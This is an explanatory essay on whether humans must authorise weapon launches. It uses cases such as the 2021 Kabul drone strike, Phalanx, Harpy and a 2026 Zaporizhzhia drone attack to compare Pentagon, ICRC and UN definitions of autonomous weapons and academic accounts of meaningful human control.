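# Must humans authorise the launch of weapons? Human firing decisions and machine target selection

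## From a decision to attack to a weapon firing

Armed forces generally want a person to approve an attack before a weapon carries it out. Since about 1980, they have also deployed weapons that can find a target and shoot at it without anyone pressing a button at that moment. They can do both because an attack involves several decisions, and people can make some of them and leave others to a machine. This is true of a gun on a warship, a drone over a city and a nuclear missile in its silo. The decisions are easiest to see in an attack where people made all of them.

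On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American evacuation from Afghanistan, an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed aircraft flown remotely by a crew, fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. The missile killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family. The people who ordered the strike believed that he belonged to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and that an attack was imminent.

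### The six steps of an attack

American doctrine for targets that turn up at short notice has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) describes what each step must produce and allows staff to repeat steps or run several at once.

Analysts find possible targets using sensors. In Kabul, the search began with a tip about explosives in a white Corolla, as JURIST reported in *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone strike* (2023). According to the defence publisher Janes, a strike cell in Qatar assigned to disrupt plots against the evacuation then picked out Ahmadi and followed his car. At this stage, analysts can still discard a detection or add it to the no-strike list.

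To fix a target, analysts confirm what and exactly where it is, and estimate how long it will stay within reach. The doctrine calls for "positive identification" at this step, which is where the Kabul strike went wrong. Analysts saw Ahmadi load heavy, jug-like objects into the car and feared they were bomb material. Coffee or Die, an American military magazine, reported that they now appear to have been water jugs. Observers tracked the car for eight hours. If they had lost it, they would probably have had to go back a step and fix it again.

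At the step that the doctrine calls "target", a commander decides whether to approve the attack. Staff check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when forces may shoot). They also estimate the harm to civilians and choose a suitable weapon. A military lawyer, whom the Americans call the staff judge advocate, advises on the law and the rules but does not make the decision.

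The public record does not settle who approved the launch in Kabul. Janes reported that General Chris Donahue, the ground force commander at the airport, approved it. Coffee or Die, citing a briefing by the head of US Central Command, reported that the commander of the strike cell, who was on the ground in Kabul, made the decision. Perhaps the approval passed through both officers. Central Command would not discuss who held the authority to fire.

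In the "engage" step, the order goes to whoever will carry it out, and the doctrine requires that they receive and understand it. Identification is supposed to continue throughout this step in case something changes that should alter the decision. The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found evidence of a child in view two minutes before the Kabul strike, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. The attack still went ahead. Said's review found no violation of law and blamed how people had interpreted the intelligence. In the assessment step that follows an attack, analysts confirm where the weapon hit, make a first estimate of the damage and may recommend a second strike.

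The Kabul strike's eight-hour timeline was compressed, as Just Security noted in *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, and Said himself warned against generalising from a "self-defense strike" to strikes that allow more planning. When commanders know about a target beforehand, the choice starts much earlier and involves more people. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) traces NATO's procedure. The alliance's governing council decides which sets of targets its staff may consider. Staff then research individual candidates, review whether each is a lawful military objective, and rank those that remain on a list that goes to the units. Before firing, the unit must still confirm that the target in front of it is the one on the list. Sari concludes that selection gradually narrows a pool of candidates, with no single moment of choice,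 and that people could in principle delegate each stage to a machine.

Delegation can also come from putting the sensor and the weapon on the same platform. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that an aircraft carrying both may be able to complete all six steps alone, with much shorter coordination and approval. They had crewed aircraft in mind, but the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft, already goes through the whole sequence without a crew's input. Sari writes that once an engagement begins, Phalanx searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit.

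### Authorising, activating, triggering, selecting, engaging

People who argue about these weapons often say that a human or a machine "decides to fire", a phrase that can mean at least five different things.

- To authorise is to give permission for an attack. The permission may cover one target, as in Kabul, or a whole class of targets that nobody has seen yet.
- To activate a weapon is to switch it into a state in which it may attack without any further human act. Nobody activated anything in this sense in Kabul, since the Hellfire would have stayed on its rail for ever if the crew had done nothing.
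- To trigger a weapon is to perform the act that makes it fire or leave its launcher.
- To select a target is to settle which particular object or person the weapon will attack.
- To engage is to apply force to the target that someone or something has selected.

The order of these acts is not fixed. In Kabul, people selected the car, a commander authorised the attack, a crew triggered the missile and the missile engaged the car. With Phalanx, permission comes first and covers any incoming missile of the right kind. The crew activates the gun, and the machine then selects the target and triggers the gun. The person who switched it on may have made a good decision, but it was about a category of threat, before any particular missile was in the air.

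An attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia falls between these two. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones struck a petrol station there and killed three civilians. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by the New York Times, Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed a drone to fly to the station and that the drone then picked its final target on its own. The target was probably a propane tank, a kind of object its software had learned to recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has documented from a Russian drone with an experimental targeting system of this kind.

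The evidence is decent, though it comes from one side of the war. The drones carried cameras but no antenna that an operator could have used to reach them, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. Investigators also found a small, unencrypted Nvidia computer, and they say its code showed what kinds of target the drone would attack. However, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article, whose reporters photographed the computers from two other drones.

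| | Kabul, 2021 | Zaporizhzhia, 2026, on the Ukrainian account | Phalanx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise | A commander, for one car | Russian forces, for a petrol station | Commanders, in advance, for a class of threats |
| Activate | No such step | The people who sent the drone off | The ship's crew |
| Select | Analysts and a commander | People chose the station; the drone chose the object there | The gun's computer |
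| Trigger | The aircraft's crew | The people who sent the drone off | The gun's computer |
| Engage | The missile | The drone | The gun |

The middle column is ambiguous. A human selected the target in Zaporizhzhia if the target was the petrol station, but apparently not if it was a tank standing in the petrol station. Sari finds the same ambiguity in the legal debate, where some people use "selection" for the whole process, including the human choice of a category, and others use it only for the step when the machine finds an instance of that category. The ambiguity matters because the official definitions of autonomous weapons depend on this word.

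### Three meanings of "launch"

In the narrowest sense, a launch is the physical departure of a munition from its rail, tube or catapult. Donahue approved a launch of this kind. Lawyers more often speak of launching an attack, which means starting one. The law of war forbids commanders to launch an attack with any weapon, whether a missile or a gun, if they expect it to do disproportionate harm to civilians. A "nuclear launch" usually means the whole sequence from a national leader's order to the departure of the missiles, including the steps that involve codes and crews.

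For a Hellfire, the first two senses hardly differ, because people have already picked the target and the missile reaches it within seconds or minutes. They differ much more for a weapon that searches for its target, such as Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and destroys enemy radar emitters. A person launches the Harpy, but the attack on a particular radar could be said to begin either at launch or when the drone finds that radar, which may have been switched off at launch. Someone could therefore keep a promise that "a human will authorise every launch" with a Harpy even though nobody had approved an attack on that radar rather than another.

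With nuclear missiles, the difficulty lies mostly in deciding whether to launch, because planners choose the targets long in advance.

### In, on and out of the loop

The most common shorthand for the human's role is the "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the three usual labels to the Pentagon's categories. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and engage targets by itself, but an operator watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention once somebody has activated it.

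The labels are useful for a first sorting. They have no agreed legal standing, as Outlook India pointed out in *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), and how much control a person really has depends on the weapon's design, how forces use it and whether there is time to intervene. The same weapon can also fit different labels, depending on what its users let it do. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can run an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on" the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator must make the final call to engage or abort, which puts that person "in" the loop.

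A bigger problem is that nobody can tell from the label which decision the human makes. Take three weapons that would all count as having a person in the loop:

- A soldier picks out a tank and fires a guided missile that steers itself the rest of the way. The soldier selected the target and triggered the weapon.
- An Altius operator looks at a target that the drone has found and consents. The software did the searching and proposed the candidate; the operator approved it.
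- In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose groups of targets on their screens. According to Just Security, each drone also carried software that could identify and prioritise targets and keep it flying if the radio link failed. The operators had chosen the group, and software could have had a say in which aircraft each drone hit.

Software may also have narrowed the list of possible targets considerably before the weapon's operator sees it. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for instance, uses computer vision to detect and classify objects in video and satellite images. A person has to act on Maven's output before anyone applies force, so Maven is not itself a weapon. But Sari warns that some automated processes may leave the operator with little to do except confirm the output.

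"On the loop" is no more precise. It means that a person can stop the weapon, but that person may not have chosen or approved anything. "Out of the loop" wrongly suggests that no one is involved. Someone gave the authorisation, someone described what the weapon should look for and someone switched it on. Asking who performs each of these actions is therefore more useful than asking where the human stands in the loop.

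### Two separate questions

Most of the dispute about human control is about whether a person must make two of those decisions: approving the firing and choosing the target.

Whether a human chooses the target and whether a human approves the firing are separate questions. In Kabul people did both, and ten people still died, so human decisions at every step do not guarantee a good result. An Altius operator approves firing at a target that a machine has proposed. Once its crew has activated it, Phalanx can fire without a human choosing the target or giving approval at the moment of firing. A system could also let people choose the targets but fire without their approval, for example by launching missiles automatically on signs of an attack, at targets that planners had picked years before.

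Both questions are pressing in 2026, the year of the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, because armed forces are investing heavily in such weapons. On 30 September the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In November a UN conference in Geneva ended with a plan to work out a possible accord by 2028 but, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), without a commitment to make its rules binding.

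## Launching a weapon and choosing its target

The official definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on who chooses the target, not who launches the weapon. A drone that a soldier throws into the air may be autonomous, while a cruise missile that steers itself for an hour is not if somebody has already chosen the bridge it will hit.

### The Pentagon's definitions

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs how the American armed forces develop and use these weapons, gives the most detailed definitions. It calls a weapon system autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Some are also "operator-supervised", which means they are designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. These weapons still count as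 autonomous, because an operator who can stop an attack has not necessarily chosen its target.

A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. On its own, it may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself during the last part of the flight.

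The line between the categories therefore depends on what counts as selecting a target. The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of target does not qualify, even one as narrow as a single model of tank. An officer who sends a weapon against the six tanks on a certain road has selected a target, but if the officer sends it to find and attack T-72s, the weapon selects the target.

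The two main definitions overlap because the Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what people intend them to do. A drone that can find targets on its own can count as semi-autonomous if its users always choose the target. According to Just Security, only doctrine and policy keep some weapons in the semi-autonomous category. Their users could move them into the autonomous category by changing an order, without changing the hardware.

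Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them, but purely semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. A weapon with both modes needs it only if somebody intends to use the autonomous mode.

The directive does not cover some weapons, including mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire. It would therefore not apply to a mine that could distinguish submarines from ships and attack only submarines, even though such a mine would match the definition of an autonomous weapon almost word for word.

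These definitions may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

### The Red Cross definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, has a shorter definition, which Sari quotes in its 2026 wording. It covers weapons that select and engage "one or more targets without human intervention". In its 2021 position, the Committee explained that somebody activates the weapon, which later starts a strike by itself when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile. The user does not choose, or even know, the precise target or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

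The Pentagon and the ICRC agree about most weapons. Both would call the Harpy autonomous, but not a missile that flies to fixed coordinates. They seem to disagree about groups of targets. Suppose an operator sends a drone with a single warhead against a formation of ten tanks and lets the drone choose which one to hit. Under the Pentagon's definition, the operator has selected the target, since a particular formation is a specific target group. But the operator does not know which tank the drone will destroy, so the weapon looks autonomous under the ICRC's description, unless the whole formation counts as the target.

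Diplomats in the UN talks on these weapons have moved towards the Pentagon's answer. Their June 2026 draft, which Sari analyses, excludes a weapon if the personnel behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". The March version of that sentence mentioned only specific targets.

The ICRC's emphasis on what the user knows brings out that a person can know the target without knowing when the weapon will fire, a point the American definition leaves in the background. The Pentagon lists "timing of when to fire" among the jobs a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself. The drafters presumably had in mind something like a fire-control computer that waits for the best moment to shoot, but their wording does not limit how long the machine may wait or what it may wait for.

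### Four combinations

Either people or a machine can choose a weapon's target, and either can fire it. All four combinations are possible.

| | People chose the target | The machine chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| A person fires | Laser-guided bomb | Radar-hunting loitering munition |
| No person fires | Purely automatic retaliation system with stored targets | Torpedo-launching mine |

An aircraft's crew releases a laser-guided bomb while somebody in the air or on the ground holds a laser on the target, and the bomb steers towards the reflected light. If that person moves the laser to a different building, the bomb will turn towards it, so people are choosing the target until almost the moment of impact. Most people probably imagine this combination of human launch and human target selection when they hear that a human must authorise a launch.

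The Harpy is the standard example of a weapon that a person fires without choosing what it hits. Before launch, its users programme an area for it to patrol. Once there, it circles and searches for radar signals, compares each one with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. According to its manufacturer, it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. Its users know what kind of target it will attack but, as Sari points out, they do not need to know where any radar is before they launch it. They might not even know whether there is one in the area.

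In an automatic retaliation system, people would choose the targets and a machine would determine when to launch. If its sensors picked up strong enough signs of an attack, the system would fire missiles at the preselected targets without a human order. No government has acknowledged running such a system with no people in it, and the best-known similar system, the Soviet Union's Perimeter, reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. On a literal reading, a fully automatic version would still fit the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, because that definition depends mainly on who selects the targets, not on who orders the launch. The Pentagon could not actually use this as a loophole, since other rules cover nuclear weapons.

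In the last combination, people neither launch the weapon nor choose its target. During the Cold War the US Navy laid a mine called Captor, which sat moored in deep water, listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo when it detected one. A crew had laid the mine and switched it on, possibly weeks earlier, but nobody launched the torpedo or picked the submarine. Phalanx, the ship's gun that chooses its own targets once its crew has activated it, also belongs in this group.

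Sari would not say that every mine selects its target. An ordinary contact mine explodes under whatever touches it, without searching for targets or comparing them, so he thinks it reacts to a target without selecting one. Captor did more, because it had to tell a submarine from a surface ship before it released the torpedo.

Requiring a human to launch a weapon does not ensure that a human chooses its target, so anyone who wants both has to ask for both. A person launches the Harpy, for example, but does not choose what it hits. Similarly, a government that promised only that people would choose every target could keep that promise even if its missiles launched without a human order.

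Official language often conflates launching a weapon with choosing its target. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, and the new text describes "human in the loop" systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions". A Harpy has a human in the loop by that standard, since a person launches it, but not by the Congressional Research Service's standard, which requires an operator to have selected the target.

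A machine can also choose the target when the weapon is simple. A crew might drop a laser-guided bomb on a building that targeting software selected. CSIS argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and sets the time of a strike is a weapon system in its own right, and that the definition should cover it. Sari would exclude software that only advises, such as Project Maven, because a person still has to act on its output. People have chosen the building if an analyst weighs the software's suggestion and could reject it, but if the analyst merely confirms whatever appears on the screen, the attack belongs in the right-hand column of the table, even though the bomb and the crew are the same.

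### A missile that finds its target after launch

Many missiles are close to the boundary between weapons whose targets a person chooses and weapons that choose their own. Some lock on to a target before they leave the aircraft, so the pilot can see what the missile has picked up. Others lock on after launch. They fly towards the place where the target should be, switch on a seeker (the sensor in the nose) and home in on what it finds. By then the operator may be far away and may have no link to the missile.

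The Department of Defense counts these missiles as semi-autonomous provided that their users rely on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only targets the operator selected. The directive calls the space the seeker can search its "acquisition basket". Whether the human or the missile selected the target therefore depends on what is in the basket when the seeker turns on.

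Suppose a missile takes one minute to reach a tank driving at 40 kilometres an hour. The tank can travel almost 700 metres in that time, so the seeker has to search an area at least that wide around the tank's last position. In an empty desert, that area will contain only the tank the operator chose, and the missile will hit it. On a crowded battlefield, the area may contain three tanks, and the missile's software will determine which one it hits, even though the operator has done the same thing as in the desert.

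The condition is about probability, so it allows the missile to attack the wrong tank in some cases. That seems reasonable for a weapon that people aim, since soldiers also miss with rifles. It becomes less reasonable as such errors become more likely, and the directive sets no threshold at which the operator no longer counts as selecting the target.

The American HARM missile and the Harpy both home in on radar signals, but they sit at opposite ends of this range. An aircrew fires HARM at a radar that it has already identified, and the missile has only a short flight in which to find it. HARM's seeker mostly serves to improve the aim. The Harpy can search for two and a half hours and cover more than 300 miles, according to figures that Sari cites. Sari notes that if users widen the limits on a missile like HARM, so that it may attack any target of a given class within a search area, it starts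 to become a weapon that selects its own targets.

Allowing a weapon to attack a substitute target has a similar effect. The Israeli company Rafael makes a guided bomb, the SPICE-250, which can recognise types of target from images. The operator normally assigns a particular target to each bomb. Rafael has said that users must decide, as a matter of their own policy, whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find that target. It has also said that it might later add automatic selection of a second target. A bomb with a fallback option could be launched at a target chosen by a person and then select a different one itself.

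States have argued over fire-and-forget and homing missiles in the UN talks because some delegations feared that a broad definition of autonomous weapons would include them, even though armed forces already use them lawfully. The exclusion for specific targets and groups of targets addresses most of that concern, as long as the missile attacks the target that a person determined.

### The tank formation that scatters

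Just Security describes a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a specific target group under the Pentagon's definition, so the swarm is semi-autonomous when it takes off. By the time it arrives, the tanks have split up to look for cover. May the drones now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation?

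According to Just Security, this would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the original choice. It would also be unclear whether the commander who approved the attack was responsible if the drones then broke the law of war. The directive does not settle the matter, because it gives examples of specific target groups but no test for how tightly bounded a group must be.

Whether people would still have chosen the targets depends largely on how the drones would recognise the tanks. If a reconnaissance drone had followed each tank from the moment the formation broke up and passed on its position, the swarm would still be attacking the tanks that people had chosen, because continuous tracking would connect each tank hit to one that somebody had seen.

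Without that link, the swarm has only a description of what a tank looks like. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in an area of more than 300 square kilometres. That area could also contain tanks from another unit, wrecks, or tanks whose crews are trying to surrender. A drone that attacks the first tank it finds there is selecting a member of a class, and the Pentagon's definition of a specific target group excludes "a particular model of tank".

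Drawing a boundary around the search area does not fix this. The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or ask an operator for more input. For the scattered formation, that seems to call for ending the attack or asking again. But the commander could have intended from the start for the swarm to destroy any tank within 10 kilometres. The drones would then be choosing the tanks while still acting within the commander's intentions.

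The boundary does matter when it is tight enough. If the tanks have moved only a few hundred metres and there is no other armour in the region, almost any tank the drones find will be one of the original group. The Pentagon applies the same test to missiles that lock on after launch, but over a smaller search area. The most defensible reading is that the swarm is semi-autonomous while its users have good grounds to expect it to find only those tanks, and autonomous once they no longer do. On that reading, a weapon can change category in flight even though nobody has altered it, and the person who launched it may not find out.

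### Whether setting the criteria is already choosing

All of this assumes that there is a real difference between a person who chooses a target and a machine that does. Tim McFarland, the author of a book on autonomous weapons and the law of war, disputes the contrast in the ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control*, a blog post that followed a conference in Melbourne in March 2018. (Posts on that blog do not state the Committee's policy.)

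McFarland notes that such a weapon contains a computer, which takes in sensor data and sends the weapon instructions. Unless something malfunctions, the computer's software determines everything the weapon does, including when it attacks. People wrote that software, so they defined the process that leads to an attack, even if it differs from the process a human would follow. He concludes that the control system lets humans exercise control and does not take it away from them.

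On this view, choosing between an ordinary weapon and an autonomous one means choosing between two kinds of human decision. A person using an ordinary weapon decides during the attack, whereas an autonomous weapon carries out a process that people settled earlier. McFarland accepts that it is technically correct to say that the weapon selects targets, but he thinks the phrase is misleading because an inanimate object cannot make decisions in the sense that matters.

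In the UN talks in 2018, the British government suggested that Phalanx detects targets according to parameters its controller has specified, but does not both detect and select a target by its own reasoning. If so, whoever set the parameters selected the target. The Pentagon's wording has also moved away from suggesting independence. The Department of Defense (2012) referred to munitions that can "independently select and discriminate targets", whereas the 2023 directive refers to "automated target selection".

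McFarland's view has much in its favour. It stops people from shifting blame to the weapon as if it were a person, and it explains why the law still binds whoever uses one. It is weaker on who the human is. The engineer who wrote the software may have finished years before the war and know nothing about the attack. The commander who activates the weapon knows about the attack but may not know how the software tells a tank from a tractor. Both contributed to the result, and possibly neither could have said what the weapon would hit.

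Software that learns is also a problem for the argument. One reader of the post doubted that programmers could control what a machine would learn. The reply was that developers would have to constrain what it could learn and test that its behaviour stayed within acceptable limits. People would then control the limits, but not each result within them. The reply left open whether developers must anticipate every change in the machine's behaviour, and whether new behaviour would need a new legal review.

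Sari's account of targeting offers a stronger version of the objection. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, staff and commanders narrow down the possible targets over many stages, rather than choosing one at a single stage. Even with an autonomous weapon, people carry out the early stages, so in Sari's view neither the identification nor the selection of a target is ever fully automated.

He examines how people and the weapon divide the work when the weapon searches an area for more than one kind of target, such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns. The table compares this with an attack on a bridge that people have chosen in advance.

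| Stage | Missile sent to a particular bridge | Weapon that searches for air defences and guns |
|---|---|---|
| Settle which kinds of target forces may attack | People | People |
| Find a candidate | People find the bridge | The weapon finds a vehicle |
| Assess the evidence | People | The weapon, to a level of certainty that people set |
| Judge whether the target is lawful | People, for this bridge | People, for the whole class |
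| Choose between candidates | People | The weapon, by a rule that people set |
| Confirm that this is the target | People | The weapon |

People take part in four of the six stages in the right-hand column, so McFarland is right that the weapon does not act alone. But they only help determine a class, a threshold or a rule, and no row shows a person choosing which vehicle the weapon will attack.

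Objects can be misidentified even when the class of targets has been described correctly. Sari gives an example when he discusses the legal duty to verify targets. Mobile rocket launchers may be military objectives, but somebody or something must still work out whether each object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The risk of error is greater when the weapon relies on features that it learned from images, because those features only stand in for what makes the object a lawful target. A weapon can detect a radar by the transmissions that make it a target, but a weapon that has learned what launchers look like might be fooled by a lorry with a long tube on its back.

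Suppose two identical enemy radars, ten kilometres apart, are both within a Harpy's patrol area. The Harpy destroys whichever transmits first. The people who programmed and launched it act and think in exactly the same way in either case, so their decision cannot settle which radar it hits. They decide that it will attack a radar of this type, and the rest depends on the enemy's behaviour and the Harpy's software.

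McFarland's own account allows for this. He writes that operators may be making "broader, more policy-like decisions" and relying on software to carry them out against individual targets. These human decisions are important, but they are about policy. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call them selecting a target. The Pentagon does not, since its definition of a specific target group excludes general classes. Neither does the UN draft of June 2026, under which a weapon can still be autonomous when a human has determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. If setting the criteria did count as selecting, hardly any weapon would be autonomous, and the term would not distinguish a Harpy from a laser-guided bomb.

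The reply is limited because people also identify particular things by describing them. An order to sink the only ship in a harbour identifies one ship as surely as pointing at it would, if the person giving the order has checked that there is only one. If a second ship docks while the missile is on its way, the order no longer identifies a single ship, and the missile will have to select between the two.

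## What makes human control meaningful

A person can fire a weapon while deciding almost nothing about the attack. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a hypothetical person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no idea what it will hit or why.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call what this person lacks "meaningful human control". The phrase spread through Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. Horowitz and Scharre trace its first appearance to Article 36's 2013 report on British policy, but Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019) points to an earlier one, in an article on future warfare from the winter of 2001–02. By May 2014 the phrase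 was a major theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It appealed partly because diplomats could discuss what people should do without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins.

### The two premises

Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* for delegates at the UN talks, when Moyes was the managing partner of Article 36. They derive the requirement for meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a human who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the weapon in any substantive sense.

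The premises rule out a weapon that nobody controls and the person with the light bulb. They leave open almost everything in between, and Roff and Moyes mean them to, because they expect states to negotiate the rest. Their own list of what control needs has four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the result they want, how the weapon works and the place where it will operate.
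- Someone acts while that information is still relevant, and a person, a process or another system can intervene in time.
- Someone is accountable for the outcome.

The law of war places its duties of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that humans must judge each attack separately, at the tactical level, where units do the fighting. In their view, general orders from a senior commander are not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next until a human orders it to. However, one attack can involve several targets, and they concede that nobody has defined how far apart those targets may be or how long the attack may last.

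### A bomber in the rain and a drone in a box

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who has talked to more than 50 practitioners about targeting, describes a routine mission in the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018). An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a night of heavy rain and thick cloud. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim point and a recommendation of which bombs to use. The pilot also receives an estimate that the risk to civilians is low if the mission follows certain precautions. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already vetted the target.

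The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound. Because of the cloud, the pilot typically does not confirm the target by eye. When the risk to civilians is low, the pilot often does not need further approval during the flight. A computer suggests the best moment to release the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb uses satellite signals to steer itself to the coordinates. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses the law, but trusts the superiors who approved the target, the computer that timed the release and the guidance system.

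For comparison, suppose a ground crew launches a loitering munition, a radar-hunting drone like the Harpy. The crew restricts it to an area two kilometres across and thirty minutes of flight. Its target profile covers one type of enemy air-defence radar. The crew has surveyed the area and seen no civilians, but does not know whether a radar is there. The drone carries one warhead, and after launch nobody approves its target or can call it back. If it finds nothing in thirty minutes, it ditches.

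In the first case, people chose a particular compound as the target, though the person who dropped the bomb could not see it. In the second, the crew may know the area well, but nobody chose a particular radar as the target.

### What the person who fires has to know

Horowitz and Scharre set three conditions for meaningful human control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure they are acting lawfully. Developers must have designed and tested the weapon, and armed forces must have trained its operators, well enough for people to control it effectively.

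Horowitz and Scharre reached this list by looking at weapons that armed forces already use without controversy, and they consider any definition that would rule those weapons out impractical. They mainly argue against a stricter standard that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, proposed in 2014. That standard requires a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", enough time to deliberate and a way to suspend the attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have used weapons without perfect awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and that a thrown rock could never be called back.

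Both test cases fail ICRAC's standard. The pilot cannot see the compound, the crew cannot watch the drone's surroundings, and neither can stop the weapon once it is on its way.

On Horowitz and Scharre's account, the pilot has meaningful control. They discuss nearly the same case, in which a pilot strikes a fixed target that others selected. They hold the pilot responsible for carrying out the strike and those who selected the target responsible for that choice. Relying on other people is acceptable as long as it does not become blind trust.

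This pilot and the person with the light bulb both press a button when a machine suggests it. The difference is that the pilot knows what the target is, why it is a target and what the bomb will do. Ekelhof mentions that on missions against targets that turn up at short notice, pilots may get so little information that they do not know what type of target they are attacking. Such a pilot might well fail Horowitz and Scharre's own test, even though the aircraft, the bomb and the button are the same.

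The drone would probably pass too. Horowitz and Scharre do not require that anyone can recall a weapon after launch. They also accept that people control defensive guns such as Phalanx, although a crew supervises those guns and can switch them off. The drone's crew would need to know enough to be confident that any radar of that type in the area was a lawful target and that hitting it would not do excessive harm to civilians. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether a human must exercise control over each attack or could do so at a higher level, such as the rules of engagement.

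They built their definition to fit existing practice, so the F-16 mission satisfies it. That makes the definition easier for armed forces to accept, but it also means the definition cannot show whether existing practice is good enough.

Roff and Moyes are stricter about the pilot, who acts on a computer's cue. The people who know most about the compound approved it as a target at the operational level, one step above the tactical, and their approval cannot by itself amount to control over the attack. Whether the attack was under meaningful human control therefore depends on whether the briefing gave the pilot accurate information that was still relevant when the bomb fell. For a fixed military compound it probably did, unless something there had changed.

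Their verdict on the drone is less clear. They say that a commander's ability to predict the outcome tends to shrink as the area and duration increase, and this crew has kept both small. The drone has only one warhead, so it cannot attack twice. But they also want a capacity to intervene. The thirty-minute limit might count as a form of intervention, though it would not protect a family that drove into the area after ten minutes.

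### Tracking and tracing

Other accounts put less weight on the person who fires the weapon. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from the philosophy of free will, which asks when people control their actions well enough to be responsible for them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential answer, that a person's way of deciding must respond to reasons. Someone with agoraphobia, for example, may see good reason to go out and help a stranger in the street but be unable to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from a single mind to a weapon together with the people and procedures around it, and they propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

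They call the first condition tracking. The whole system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They explain this with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which knowledge depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. Suppose a commander would not attack if children were at the target. The system tracks that reason if it would detect children if they were there, would not report them if they were absent, and would change its behaviour accordingly.

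Correct results alone do not show tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It was very accurate, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A weapon could similarly hit the right vehicles in every test for the wrong reason.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. They need not be in control at the last moment. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the earlier decision to drink.

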